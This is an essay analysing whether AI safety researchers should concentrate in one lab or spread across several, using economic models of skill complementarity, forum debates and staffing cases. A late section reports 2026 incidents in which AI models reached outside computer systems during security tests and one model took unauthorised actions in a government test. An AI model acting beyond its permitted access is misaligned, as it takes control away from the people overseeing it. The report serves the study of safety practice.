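Star security analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, performed significantly worse after moving to a new firm, according to work by Groysberg and colleagues that Agrawal and colleagues summarise. The drop was smaller if the new firm had better capabilities or if members of the analyst's old team moved too. In a later study by Groysberg and Lee, stars hired to start a new activity did worse for a long time, while those hired to strengthen an existing one recovered sooner.

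If a strong person's output partly depends on her colleagues, an employer can't expect to get all of it by hiring her alone. The smaller drop at more capable firms fits complementarity. But taking old colleagues along also helped, and they bring familiarity as well as skill. An organisation that clusters strong people who haven't worked together may therefore get less from them than it expects, at least for a while.

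Other workplace studies concern effort more than knowledge. Mas and Moretti found that supermarket cashiers worked faster alongside highly productive colleagues, especially those they interacted with often. Bandiera and colleagues found that fruit pickers kept to a norm their peers set. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish these effects from the spread of ideas, because colleagues can influence each other's effort without anyone learning anything. If slower workers speed up more than fast ones do around a fast colleague, that can be an argument for mixing faster and slower workers.

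Firm-wide data show that strong people tend to share employers, but it's hard to tell why from those data. Cao and Cao built the link between better top workers and better staff into their model of Canadian firms because it matched the data. They then estimated productivity by assuming that firms match people in the best way, so their results can't test that assumption. They also had to let two equally skilled teams produce different amounts in different firms, depending on how good the match was.

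### How much could selection explain?

Bonhomme's estimates are the most direct evidence that strong people are complements, but they depend on the strong assumption that coauthors don't know in advance how good a particular project will be. A busy, successful researcher has many offers and may agree to work with another only if the idea is unusually promising.

This kind of choice can make skills look complementary when they are not. Suppose skills add, so that on an ordinary project a strong pair produces 16, a mixed pair 10 and a weak pair 4. Clustering (one strong pair and one weak pair) and mixing (two mixed pairs) then both give 20. Now suppose half of all projects rest on a brilliant idea that adds 10, and strong pairs accept only those projects, while other pairs accept any project. Strong pairs would average 26, mixed pairs 15 and weak pairs 9, so clustering would seem to give 35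 and mixing only 30.

We calculate from Bonhomme's data that, for both economists and inventors, better projects would have to account for about 30 per cent of the strongest pairs' output to remove the whole advantage of clustering the top two types. That is a large share, but not an absurd one, because more than half of the variation in two-person teams' output comes from things other than the members' types.

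Bonhomme also estimated a version in which people's types affect whom they work with and how often. Among economists, the top type was still most productive when working with others of the same type. Among inventors, the evidence of complementarity became much weaker, and the share of the variation that additive skills can't explain fell from about 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This version still doesn't account for people knowing that an idea is good before they agree to work on it.

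Selection can also leave us without the comparison we need. In the same version, economists of the highest and lowest types almost never wrote together, so the estimate of what they would produce together is based on very little data. Similarly, an organisation that never puts its strongest people with its weakest has no record of how well such teams do.

A different problem is that readers and editors may rate an article more highly when they recognise a name on it. Agrawal and colleagues describe a test by Simcoe and Waguespack at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The Task Force announced new proposals with the first author's name followed by "et al.", which sometimes hid a well-known coauthor. Proposals attracted more discussion and were more likely to be published when the well-known name was visible. Some of what coauthors seem to gain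 from a star may therefore be attention rather than better work.

Fairly strong evidence suggests that stars make their coauthors more productive, rather than strong people simply choosing each other. When deaths and dismissals separated them for reasons unrelated to their projects, the remaining coauthors' output fell, both in modern medicine and in prewar physics and chemistry. The evidence for complementarity itself is weaker and limited to joint work. It is strongest for strong economists who write together, although that result depends on how much more a top article is worth than a good one. The evidence is weaker for inventors, and there is little for researchers who share a department but no project.

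## How should strong people be divided between organisations?

Even if strong researchers produce more together than apart, whether a field should gather them in one organisation also depends on how different organisations' results combine. Most of the totals so far were simple sums.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two alternatives. His subject was public goods, which benefit everyone in a community, whoever provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what each member provided. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when the community needs a single, overwhelmingly important prize and anyone might win it. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as

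X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what the community gets. The best-shot rule has max in place of min. In AI safety, the members can be organisations instead of people.

### Four people, two organisations

The four people with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 now work in two organisations, each with one team of two.

| How the organisations' results combine | Both teammates must succeed: clustering | Both teammates must succeed: mixing | Either teammate is enough: clustering | Either teammate is enough: mixing |
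|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results add | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Only the best organisation counts | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Only the worst organisation counts | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Every organisation must succeed | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.7425 | 0.9025 |

Knowing that teammates' skills are complements (a positive cross derivative) is not enough to decide where people should work, because the answer also depends on how the organisations' results combine. If both teammates must succeed, their skills are complements, but clustering loses when only the worst organisation counts, because it leaves one organisation with two weaker people and a success rate of 0.25. When only the best organisation counts, clustering wins by 0.36, more than twice its lead when results add. If either teammate is enough, mixing wins unless only the best organisation counts, in which case it loses by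 0.04.

The two middle rows compare success rates. A thief who can choose either organisation will rob the less secure one, so only the lower rate matters. In the last row, each organisation makes one attempt and both must succeed.

The row for the best organisation assumes that people must decide in advance which organisation to rely on. Suppose they can instead wait and use whichever succeeds. If an organisation needs both teammates to succeed, the chance that at least one organisation succeeds is 0.86 with clustering and 0.70 with mixing. If it needs only one of them, the chance is 0.9975 for both groupings, because a success by any of the four people is enough.

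### How much weight does the worst organisation need?

Few real cases are as extreme as these. Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as the limiting cases of "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, where every contribution still has some effect.

Suppose the worst organisation's success rate has a weight of λ and the best one's has a weight of 1 − λ. If both teammates must succeed, clustering gives

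0.25λ + 0.81(1 − λ)

while mixing gives 0.45 whatever the weights. Mixing is better when λ is more than about 0.64. If either teammate is enough, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.17.

Mixing strong and weak people is better when the weight on the worst organisation exceeds a threshold. If both teammates must succeed, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is the stronger people's skill and b the weaker people's, which is always more than half. If one teammate's success is enough, the threshold is f/(f + g), where f is the stronger people's chance of failure and g the weaker people's. This is always less than half, so someone who thinks colleagues catch one another's mistakes needs less concern about the worst organisation to favour spreading strong people out.

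### Shared methods and separate accidents

A published safety method is close to a best-shot good. If one organisation finds a reliable way to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, every developer can use it, and a second, worse method adds little. This is a reason for the people most likely to find such a method to work at the same organisation, provided they work better together.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single discovery of this kind will be enough, and that safety will take several layers of defence and a great deal of infrastructure, before and after a model's release. Each company would have to build much of that infrastructure for its own models. Good safeguards at one company don't prevent an accident at another, so if one accident could harm everyone, the company with the weakest safeguards matters most. With several layers inside each company, any of which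 can stop the harm, this is the case in the table where mixing does better, by 0.95 to 0.75.

The rule also affects how much organisations do voluntarily. Suppose one organisation's safety is 0.81 and another's is 0.25. If only the best counts, improving the second to 0.45 adds nothing to the common result, so it may leave the work to the first. If only the worst counts, its whole improvement benefits everyone. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall furthest short of what a community needs under the best-shot rule, and much less short under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments where people contributed one after another.

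The result is less reassuring for AI companies than for a community in which everyone cares about the outcome. A company that cares little about safety can keep the level low for everybody, and its rivals can't make up for this by working harder on their own models. A company with two strong safety researchers could raise the worst outcome from 0.25 to 0.45 by swapping one of them for a weaker person at its rival, but it is hard to imagine a company offering that trade, so the researchers themselves have to decide to move.

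### Anthropic or Google DeepMind?

In late 2024, Mark Xu, a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, suggested that too many safety researchers might be choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind. Both companies build some of the most capable AI models. DeepMind had a lot of talent and owned a lot of computers, so it might build the smartest models and then need a strong safety department. Anthropic rented its computers and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon stopped renting to it.

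Xu also thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, and that this might attract more people than was best for the field. He had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. He acknowledged that researchers at DeepMind had more politics and bureaucracy to deal with and might get less done.

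The commenter kave replied to Xu that this depended on whether safety at a lab was "more of an O-ring process or a swiss-cheese process". An example with one researcher and two labs shows the difference. She has a skill of 0.9 at a safety task that someone with a skill of 0.5 would otherwise do. The rest of the safety work succeeds 80 per cent of the time at the first lab and 40 per cent at the second.

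| | Gain at the first lab | Gain at the second lab |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring: her task and the rest must both succeed | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Swiss cheese: either is enough | 0.08 | 0.24 |

She adds more where everything else already works well on the O-ring view, and where there is less to fall back on according to the Swiss-cheese view. kave added that people who hold the O-ring view might be less keen to work at any company of this kind. On that view, if the rest of a lab's safety work succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, she would add 0.04 there, however good she was.

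But kave's distinction leaves out how much each lab's safety matters to everyone else. On the O-ring view, she should choose the second lab if its safety matters more than twice as much as the first's. Xu's point about DeepMind's computers is an argument of this kind. If only the less safe lab counts, she should go there on either view, because joining it raises the lower of the two success rates from 0.20 to 0.36 under the O-ring rule and from 0.70 to 0.90 under the Swiss-cheese rule. Joining the safer lab wouldn't change the lower rate.

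Another commenter argued that having many strong safety researchers in one place might bring compounding returns, because they could collaborate, learn from one another and give each other feedback. Evidence from science partly supports this. Scientists produced less after losing a recent coauthor, but Waldinger found no such drop after they lost a department colleague. Anthropic's concentration of talent is therefore a better reason to join for someone who would work on a project with these people than for someone who would only work at the same company.

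The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher, and thought DeepMind's size and bureaucracy would make it harder to influence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gives the guess some support, reporting that safety researchers at DeepMind said resources were harder to get there. This is hearsay from acquaintances, and it could support joining either lab. A lack of resources makes each researcher less productive, but it may also mean the safety team needs more people with influence.

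Concentrating safety researchers in a company doesn't give them much influence there, either. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated how AI companies are staffed and compared their investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside what they spend on making their systems more powerful.

### At least one good lab

A commenter named Ray favoured Anthropic for a different reason. Ray had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture at Anthropic and DeepMind, and thought neither was good enough. Ray believed that Anthropic might still become good enough but that it was too late for DeepMind, and having at least one good lab seemed valuable to Ray.

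A best-shot argument with a threshold favours concentrating strong people in one organisation, even if they don't make one another more productive, because extra people have no effect until there are enough of them to reach the threshold. Suppose a lab changes course only if at least six of its senior staff push for it, and ten such people are available. If five join each of two labs, neither lab changes course, but if six join the same lab, that lab does.

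The argument depends on what the good lab would do for the rest of the field. If it showed regulators what was possible, or published methods that its rivals adopted, one good lab might be enough. If its rivals ignored it, the danger from the worst lab would remain. Ray's low opinion of DeepMind was also open to dispute. Another participant believed DeepMind had given more thought than Anthropic to international coordination, and praised DeepMind for engaging publicly with arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said he supported an international research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But the same participant noted that Google ultimately controls DeepMind, so it was unclear how much Hassabis's opinion would count.

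Someone else told Ray that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, is valuable wherever it is done, at least if the company publishes it. Ray replied that the discussion was about the side effects of joining a company. They were using different rules for combining results, since published research can be a best-shot good even when the safety of each company's own models is not.

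Xu thought the choice between the two companies probably mattered less than the choice between AI companies and other employers, such as government institutes and nonprofits. He warned that if AI caused a serious disaster, the public might see people who had worked for its developers as corrupted, much as some climate campaigners distrust people who have worked for oil companies. Concentration increases this risk, because one scandal could discredit most of the field's experts at once.

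One reply named three people who had left such companies without obvious harm to their reputations. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center and then to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute, and later announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving it to start a nonprofit for alignment research. Xu answered that he was worried about what would happen after a future disaster, so careers that have gone well so far don't settle the question. They do show that people can leave these companies, which makes concentration easier to reverse.

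### Ten researchers in one place

In a 2021 online discussion, participants considered whether AI safety needed more than one organisation. One claimed that ten top researchers would be far more productive in one organisation than spread across five, each with two of them and a couple of other people. They wouldn't have to live in the same place, he or she added, as long as they communicated heavily. Another participant answered that the burden of communication grows quickly with size, and that a small, centrally coordinated organisation often does better than one that has to run everything. Startups, for example, are often advised to outsource work that isn't central to their business.

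An organisation of ten people contains 45 pairs. Two organisations of five contain 20 pairs in total, and five organisations of two contain 5. Suppose each researcher can benefit from working closely with at most two others. Each of these partnerships adds 2 units of output, while meetings and messages reduce output by 0.3 units for every pair in the same organisation.

| Arrangement | Useful partnerships | Pairs in contact | Net gain |
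|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation of ten | 10 | 45 | 6.5 |
| Two organisations of five | 10 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Five organisations of two | 5 | 5 | 8.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how both participants could be partly right. Pairs are too small for everyone to find enough good partners, and a group of ten spends time on unnecessary contacts. A large organisation can avoid some of this wasted time by dividing into teams, but it then loses some of the heavy communication that the first participant wanted.

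The comparison also leaves out the difference between the size of an organisation and the size of a team. Suppose researchers work in pairs, both members must succeed, and the field has ten people with a skill of 0.9 and ten with a skill of 0.5. If the ten strong people share an organisation, they form five pairs that produce 0.81 each, and the others form five pairs elsewhere that produce 0.25 each, for a total of 5.3. The total is the same if five organisations each have one strong pair and one weaker pair. Spreading the strong people out in pairs therefore doesn't reduce total output in this example, and it gives every organisation a strong team.

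Spreading strong people out greatly reduces output when projects need more of them than each organisation has. If a project needed four people and all of them had to succeed, four strong people would produce 0.66, but two strong and two weaker people would produce only 0.20. The evidence for complementarity comes mainly from pairs of coauthors and inventors, so it supports keeping strong pairs together more than it supports putting ten people under one employer.

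Organisations can also do different things for the same cause. The participant who favoured one organisation agreed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had complemented each other, because the Oxford institute made strange ideas look academically respectable. Another participant doubted that Anthropic could replace all the others, because it was a commercial company and seemed unlikely to do purely theoretical research that had no application to existing systems. Bringing everyone into one organisation could therefore narrow the range of work.

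One EA Forum post made a related case for funding new organisations. It argued that the field would lose little even if more than half of them failed, because many of the people they employed would otherwise have been unable to contribute. Some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. The argument is plausible for people whom existing organisations turn away, but less so for a strong founder, who could probably have had a good job elsewhere.

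### What concentration costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a long account of his reasons, published before he started, he took seriously the concern that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's safety talent. People in one company may come to think alike, become less willing to criticise it, and all suffer if it fails. Some of them might also be more useful elsewhere.

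Thinking alike matters most when researchers are supposed to find one another's mistakes. Suppose ten people review a safety plan with a serious flaw, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if they all work in one organisation, and there is also a 10 per cent chance that an assumption shared there hides the flaw from everybody, all ten miss it about 10 per cent of the time. Adding five more reviewers from the same organisation would make almost no difference. If five of the original ten work in a second organisation instead, and its shared assumptions are independent of the first's, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

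People at different organisations may still share the same assumptions, though. If two organisations hire from the same courses and their staff read the same papers, both may miss the same flaw. A single organisation can also bring in different views by recruiting people from different fields or paying outsiders to look for mistakes.

Outsiders may also be freer to criticise. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also planned to accept Anthropic shares, which could lose value if the company put safety ahead of profit.

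In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee doubted that the value of the shares affected his judgement much, but acknowledged that his social circle and the status of his job might bias him. Another participant recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably harms judgement more than owning shares does. If so, an employee who gave up the shares would still be a less independent critic than someone outside the company.

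Funding can extend the same influence beyond the company. One critic of the industry feared that if most money for AI safety came from Anthropic's shareholders, people in the field would pursue technical jobs and neglect regulation and protest, and those who regard Anthropic as no better than its rivals would struggle to find support. This is a prediction by an opponent of the company, but counting where people work would miss the risk it describes, because a formally independent organisation can still rely on donations from Anthropic's staff.

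The danger of a single point of failure is easier to calculate. Suppose each organisation has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing or giving up safety work, and ten strong researchers work either in one organisation or in five. On average, the field loses one researcher either way. But the chance of losing all ten is 10 per cent with one organisation and 1 in 100,000 with five, if the five fail independently.

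The benefit of spreading researchers out in case an organisation fails depends on whether losing the last few researchers would do more harm than losing the first few. If the value of n researchers is √n, the expected value is 2.85 with one organisation and 2.99 with five, a gain of about 5 per cent. That is smaller than the 18 per cent gain from clustering rather than mixing when skills multiply and results add. The case for several organisations would be much stronger if the field could never recover from losing everyone. It would be weaker if the organisations depended on the same donors or computer suppliers, because they might fail together.

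### How concentrated is the field?

The highest estimate of Anthropic's share comes from another forum discussion, where a participant claimed that the company employed more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism. Someone questioned this, especially if the count included people in non-technical jobs. The participant replied that the estimate came from spreadsheets made over several years, and put the current share at around 55 per cent. The figure in the spreadsheets was higher, but the participant thought it was an overcount.

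This is one person's estimate, and it depends heavily on how much extra weight strong people are given. If Anthropic employed 30 of every 100 safety people and each counted three times as much as a person elsewhere, its share would be 90 out of 160, or 56 per cent. If everyone counted equally, it would be 30 per cent. The estimate also covers only people in effective altruism, so it leaves out many who work on AI safety in universities, governments and companies.

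A separate count of technical safety researchers listed so few at Anthropic and DeepMind that a reader questioned the figures. The compiler had estimated them partly from published research plans and results, and conceded that they might be too low. Without an agreed definition of a safety researcher, we can't say whether Anthropic employs most of the field's strongest people or a much smaller share.

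Carlsmith decided to add to the concentration anyway, because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place than anywhere else for him to do the particular work he had in mind. He also saw a benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus. For one person this can easily be right, since one more employee adds very little to the risk of groupthink or collapse. But fifty people can each make the same reasonable choice and together produce a concentration that none of them wanted. People who think the field is already too concentrated should therefore join the crowded organisation only if the job there is clearly better than their alternatives.

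### Can researchers share too much?

Concentration may also lead a community to agree too early. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) models scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, then sees her own results and those of the scientists she is connected to. In the simulations, communities with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better method.

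In a simplified example, an old method is known to work half the time, and a new one actually works 60 per cent of the time. Four groups each try the new method ten times, and researchers give it up if it worked in fewer than half the trials they have seen. If the groups pool all 40 results, they have about a 7 per cent chance of giving it up, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each group sees only its own results, it has a 17 per cent chance of giving the method up, but the chance that all four do is less than 0.1 per cent.

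Separation therefore makes each group's judgement worse but makes it much more likely that somebody continues with the better method. The community gains from this only if the successful group's results eventually reach the others. Zollman (2010) found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that strong initial opinions could have a similar effect, because stubborn researchers keep testing a method after an unlucky start. One large organisation could use this effect by funding teams committed to different approaches.

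*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how robust the original result was. Fewer connections helped only in a small part of the range of conditions it examined, where learning was especially hard because the community was small, each scientist collected little data, and the two methods were nearly equally good. Under the other conditions, more communication did no harm and made scientists agree faster.

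Some questions in AI safety may meet these conditions, such as which of two long-term research programmes is more promising when few people work on either and results are ambiguous. A question that can be settled by a test anyone can repeat thousands of times on an AI system does not meet them. The models also concern who learns whose results, and where people work is an imperfect guide to that. Researchers at different organisations read one another's papers, and a company may keep its own teams from sharing their work with each other.

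## Which model fits AI safety research labs?

A research lab does several kinds of work, and skills combine differently in each. Independent research groups and safety teams at AI companies both do most of the kinds of work in this table, but only the companies can build safeguards into their own models.

| Kind of work | How skills combine | Grouping that produces most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new ideas | The best attempt counts | People with ideas lead separate groups |
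| Long experiments and engineering | Every step must work | Strong people work together |
| Safeguards | Any one layer can stop the harm | Strong people work with weaker ones, if the layers fail independently |
| Review and mentoring | The senior person's skill counts for more | Each strong person leads several others |

A single project often includes more than one of these, so a lab may need to cluster its engineers and spread out its research leads.

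### The researchers that teams ask for

MATS Research, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has twice interviewed people who lead, fund or hire for the field's teams. After 31 interviews in early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues described three types of researcher. Connectors develop new research agendas from theory and original ideas. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do their best work as managers and communicators.

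Safety teams in the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, so they most wanted experienced Iterators. Small independent groups wanted Iterators too, but had very little demand for more Connectors. Most of these groups had grown up around one Connector, who had founded the group to pursue their own ideas.

This resembles the model of a lead and an assistant, in which a strong person's skill adds less when she assists another strong person. Suppose two Connectors each have a 30 per cent chance of devising a good agenda. Each organisation has enough staff to pursue one agenda, and they carry out a good one successfully 80 per cent of the time. If both Connectors join the same organisation, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one of them devises a good agenda. If the organisation always recognises a good agenda, its chance of success is 0.51 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, and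 a second organisation with no Connector achieves nothing. If each Connector leads one of the organisations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent, including a 6 per cent chance that both do.

The two arrangements are almost equal only because we assumed that an organisation can tell which agenda is good. If it had to pick one at random, its chance of success would fall to 24 per cent. But Connectors shouldn't work in isolation. The people yams and colleagues interviewed said Connectors refine their ideas by regularly debating them with others. Connectors can have these debates without sharing an employer.

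Engineering looks more like O-ring production. According to yams and colleagues, almost every role at the largest AI companies requires very strong software skills. A less capable developer can get lost in their enormous codebases, and good code makes everyone's later work easier. In the second round of interviews (23 in late 2025), MATS Research found that people who put safety research into practice at these companies face a similar difficulty. For example, they must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions.

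These accounts are weaker evidence for the O-ring model than they may seem, because any manager would like a strong developer in every post, whether skills multiply or add. The interviews show what kinds of people teams want, but not how much more a strong developer produces beside other strong developers.

### Managers and mentors

The 2025 interviews found a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need very little mentoring. This makes sense for each organisation, because an expert can support more people when each needs less help. But if every organisation does it, nobody trains the juniors who will have to become the next supervisors. The shortage also gives senior researchers a reason to spread out, because another mentor helps a lab that already has enough less than one whose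 juniors have none.

Demand for managers depends on an organisation's size. In 2024, the founders of groups with fewer than ten staff usually had enough management skill between them, but groups approaching 20 staff strongly needed Amplifiers. In an online discussion of the findings, one participant guessed that a new safety team at an existing organisation would need one or two Amplifiers as managers and five to ten Iterators. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding Amplifiers was an easy way to improve the field.

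This doesn't mean the best researcher should become a manager. Several organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision often seemed less willing to compromise, and that the management posts strictly required collaborative skills. Organisations had also successfully hired Amplifiers with little experience of AI safety. A lab that can recruit a good manager from another industry has less reason to move one of its own researchers into management, because the researcher would be much harder to replace.

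### Meta's superintelligence lab

In 2025 Meta tried to assemble a strong AI team quickly by spending heavily. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring, and in June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. The group's purpose is to build more capable AI rather than to work on safety, but it is a clear example of a company deliberately clustering strong researchers.

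OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta with two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied that they had received that much. Superstar models can explain offers this large. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was around $70 billion, much of it for AI, so a researcher who made that investment 0.15 per cent more valuable would be worth about $100 million to the company.

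By the end of August, at least three of the new lab's recruits had resigned, and two of them had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups but spared the core team of new recruits. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, although executives often give such reasons when they cut jobs. In the earlier example, extra communication likewise makes a group of ten less efficient than two groups of five.

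In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang and part of a new family of models. We can't tell how much clustering contributed, because Meta also changed the leadership and greatly increased its spending on computing. We also can't infer that AI research as a whole gained, because the recruits left strong teams elsewhere. The same would be true of the smaller field of AI safety if a safety lab copied Meta, because many of its hires would come from other safety teams.

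### What Superalignment was missing

OpenAI's Superalignment team had strong people but lacked another input, computing power. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

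Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. People familiar with the team told journalists that it never received close to the share of computing power it had been promised.

Kremer's formula includes capital as well as skill, so we can estimate how much such a shortage might reduce output. If the exponent on capital is one third, as in the earlier example, a team with a fifth of the computing power it expected produces about 58 per cent as much. A ten-person team loses roughly the same share of its output if every member has a skill of 0.90 instead of 0.95. If output depends more strongly on computing power, with an exponent of one half, the team short of computing power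 produces only 45 per cent as much.

We don't know the true exponent, and a lack of computing power may not have been the team's only problem. Leike's account also describes a disagreement about the company's priorities, which more computing power might not have resolved. But another strong person may add very little to a team that can't run its experiments, so the case gives a researcher choosing between strong teams a reason to ask who controls their computing budgets and whether a promised share is binding.

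### Mistakes in the test environment

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three such incidents to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a similar incident involving one of Meta's Muse models, which Meta also blamed on a misconfiguration at an outside tester.

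Anthropic had run its models without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The tests therefore depended more on the environment being isolated. If two independent safeguards each work 90 per cent of the time, switching one off raises the chance of failure from 1 to 10 per cent. Safeguards that normally back each other up can thus become more like O-ring production during a test, when someone's mistake in setting up the environment matters most.

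These failures may have happened in work that attracts less talent. Preparing a secure test environment is engineering and operations work, and it probably brings less recognition than discovering a new alignment method. In these cases the work also involved two organisations, so each might have assumed that the other had checked the settings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a testing partner that left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off.

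The disclosures support giving test environments more attention, but they don't show whether labs had put their weakest people in charge of those environments. An excellent engineer can also overlook a setting, and a second check might have prevented the problem more cheaply than hiring a better engineer. Nor can misconfiguration explain every incident. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

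Anthropic responded partly by moving people between functions. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company temporarily reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company later moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In late November 2026 it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

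These moves fit comparative advantage if the extra security work is worth more than the product work the engineers give up. The November moves also came with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. A delay can reduce what the company loses by moving its model-builders, because some of them would have less urgent work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay, so we shouldn't treat the delay as a direct response to the misconfigurations.

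Anthropic's plans also suggest that good safety work depends on several functions at once. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and Anthropic expects many of them to require coordination across departments. In a job notice for one of its alignment teams, Anthropic said the team would work closely with the group that builds safeguards, so that researchers could quickly find out whether their solutions worked. It wanted pragmatic people with strong experimental skills, much like the Iterators in the MATS interviews.

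### When a machine takes over one task

AI systems now do some of this research and engineering, which changes what a strong person can achieve alone. Gans and Goldfarb study O-ring production in which a worker divides her time between tasks. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose a project involves writing code and interpreting the results, and its value is the quality of the code times the quality of the interpretation. A researcher who spends half her time on each achieves a quality of 0.5 on both, so the project is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine writes the code with a quality of 0.4, she can spend all her time on interpretation and achieve a quality of 1. The project is then worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

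The machine's code is worse than hers, but handing over the coding still raises the project's value, so comparing the two on coding alone would have given the wrong answer. In this example, she should hand it over once the machine's quality exceeds 0.25, half of her own.

This can also weaken the case for putting strong people together. Two researchers can work as a pair, with each doing one task full time, or each can work on a separate project with a machine doing the other task. The table compares the total value for two pairs, assuming there are enough useful projects and computing power for everyone.

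| Machine's quality | Two people at 0.9: together | Two people at 0.9: apart | Two people at 0.5: together | Two people at 0.5: apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A pair produces more by splitting up when the machine's quality is more than half of each person's skill. As machines improve, the weaker pair should split up first, because a machine can more easily replace a weak colleague. Once everyone works with a machine, each project's output depends on only one person's skill, so it no longer matters who works with whom. But if only the best project counts, the two people at 0.9 should stay together until the machine is as good as they are.

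Automation may have a similar effect on people who develop research agendas. In the earlier example, two Connectors needed separate organisations because each organisation had enough staff for only one agenda. If AI can do most of the experimental work, one organisation could pursue both agendas. The two Connectors could then work there together and discuss their ideas more often, although they might also develop the same blind spots.

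### Handing over several steps at once

People usually have to check a machine's work, and the effort of checking affects which tasks they should hand over. Demirer and colleagues consider a series of steps, several of which AI can do in a row before a person checks the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries all of those steps again.

Their numerical example has three steps, which we might think of as building a dataset, deciding which cases to exclude and writing up the analysis. The example counts only human time, not the AI's.

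| Step | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Excluding cases | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Writing up | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should build the dataset and exclude cases, and AI should write up the analysis, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three steps without interruption, about 26 per cent of attempts succeed. But a person then checks only the final result, at a cost of 4 per attempt, so the expected cost is 4/0.2565 = 15.6.

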